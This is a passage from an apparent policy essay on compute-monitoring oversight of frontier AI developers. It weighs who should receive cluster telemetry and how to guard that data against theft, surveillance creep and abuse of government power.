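If Congress does act, operators could still face several regulators. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states are free to exceed, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly supports this position. Operators could then have to send separate oversight feeds to several states, each with its own data store to protect. Illinois offers a partial solution. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, state officials must designate federal rules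 that are at least as strict as certain Illinois requirements, including the audit, and companies can comply with those rules instead. A similar clause for telemetry would let operators meet federal and state requirements with one link.

### Choosing a recipient

A private auditor could probably start soonest, since the September accord already calls for one and Illinois will soon require one. Independence is the main difficulty. Carahsoft reports that Illinois auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still hires them, and they may hope to be hired again the next year. The regulator could reduce this problem by licensing auditors, as Amodei suggests, or assigning them. Security is also a concern. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that training infrastructure attracts well-resourced state hackers, and a small audit firm with several AI clients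 would be much easier to breach than any of the clusters it checked.

A national regulator doesn't depend on the operator for fees and can compel it to answer questions, but it may lack the expertise to interpret the data. California and Illinois send incident reports to emergency-management agencies, and New York sends them to its financial regulator. Those offices may handle the reports well, but working out why a cluster's utilization fell by half overnight takes engineers, most of whom could earn far more at an AI company. Cohen told Stanton that society needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". A government may also be reluctant to find fault with a company that it regards as a national asset or relies on for its own work.

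The chip maker would understand the readings best, and NVIDIA's monitoring service already collects many of them. But NVIDIA sells chips to the operators it would be checking, and Google designs chips for its own datacenters, so it would be checking itself. A foreign government would have little reason to trust either company. Chip makers would do better to supply the measuring tools and let somebody else receive the results.

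An international body is the only one of the four that rival states might accept as a neutral recipient, but it would have to recruit its experts from countries that want each other's secrets. This is a reason to send it very little data, such as hash commitments and agreed verdicts, which would give its staff almost nothing worth stealing.

Under a domestic law, it would probably be best to split oversight between the regulator and a licensed auditor. The regulator could receive cluster totals over the link, and the auditor could examine detailed records on site when the totals looked odd. Those records could then stay there, so a breach at the regulator would not expose them.

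### Theft, wider surveillance and concentrated power

A store of data from every large cluster would be an obvious target for theft. Minute-by-minute totals from a cluster of 100,000 chips come to about 420 megabytes a year, so a year of records from ten such clusters would fit on a USB drive. A rate cap on the store would do little to protect a file that small. Nobody could rebuild a model from these totals, but they would show when each company had begun training, on what scale and how efficiently. Second-by-second readings from every chip would take up about 2.5 petabytes a year per cluster. They would be much harder to copy in full, but even a small part might reveal more than the totals.

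An intruder could also alter the stored records to make an honest operator look guilty. Signing and chaining the records would expose such changes, and the operator should keep its own copy of everything it sent.

Monitoring that begins with chip counts could later expand to cover the people who use the models. Job records can contain customers' names and alerts can contain their conversations, and collecting each might seem reasonable after some incident. An agency could also share the data it collects. New York's law lets the state office pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and exempts what it shares from public-records requests. This makes sense for a warning about a biological weapon, but if the same rule applied to job records, it could give customers' names to agencies that have nothing to do with AI safety, and the customers would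 struggle to find out.

Capping the link's data rate gives users some protection against government surveillance. A link just fast enough for cluster totals could carry fewer than 300 four-kilobyte conversations per day, even if it carried nothing else. A government that wanted to read everyone's conversations would need a much faster link, and the operator's engineers would notice the request.

Verification also concentrates power. A government that could watch every company's training in real time, and block any run, could hold back a company it disliked or pass information to one it favored. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June and the secrecy around the testing framework make this a practical concern. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that they don't become arbitrary or secret. Separating the office that holds the data from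 the one that can block a run would also help, because the second office would then have to ask for evidence and give a reason.

Existing laws contain some useful safeguards. New York's office must take reasonable precautions so that only authorized staff see reports on internal use, and its annual public report may describe incidents only in anonymized, aggregated form. Neither that report nor the Illinois equivalent may include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The Illinois law also sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

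Limits on retention conflict with Cankaya's aim of letting auditors recheck old records as their software improves. New York's rules for published documents suggest a compromise. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the unredacted information for five years. Similarly, the overseer could delete detailed telemetry readings after a few months and keep only their hashes, while the operator stored the originals and faced a penalty for losing any.

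A narrow scope is the most important safeguard and probably the hardest to maintain. The law could list the permitted readings and require several approvals, including the operator's, before anyone added to them or raised the rate cap. But clusters change often, and some changes will make the old list useless. An operator with a veto could let the feed become less and less useful by refusing to approve updates to the list. A technical panel that neither side controls could settle these disputes, if it had a deadline and the old feed kept running until it decided.
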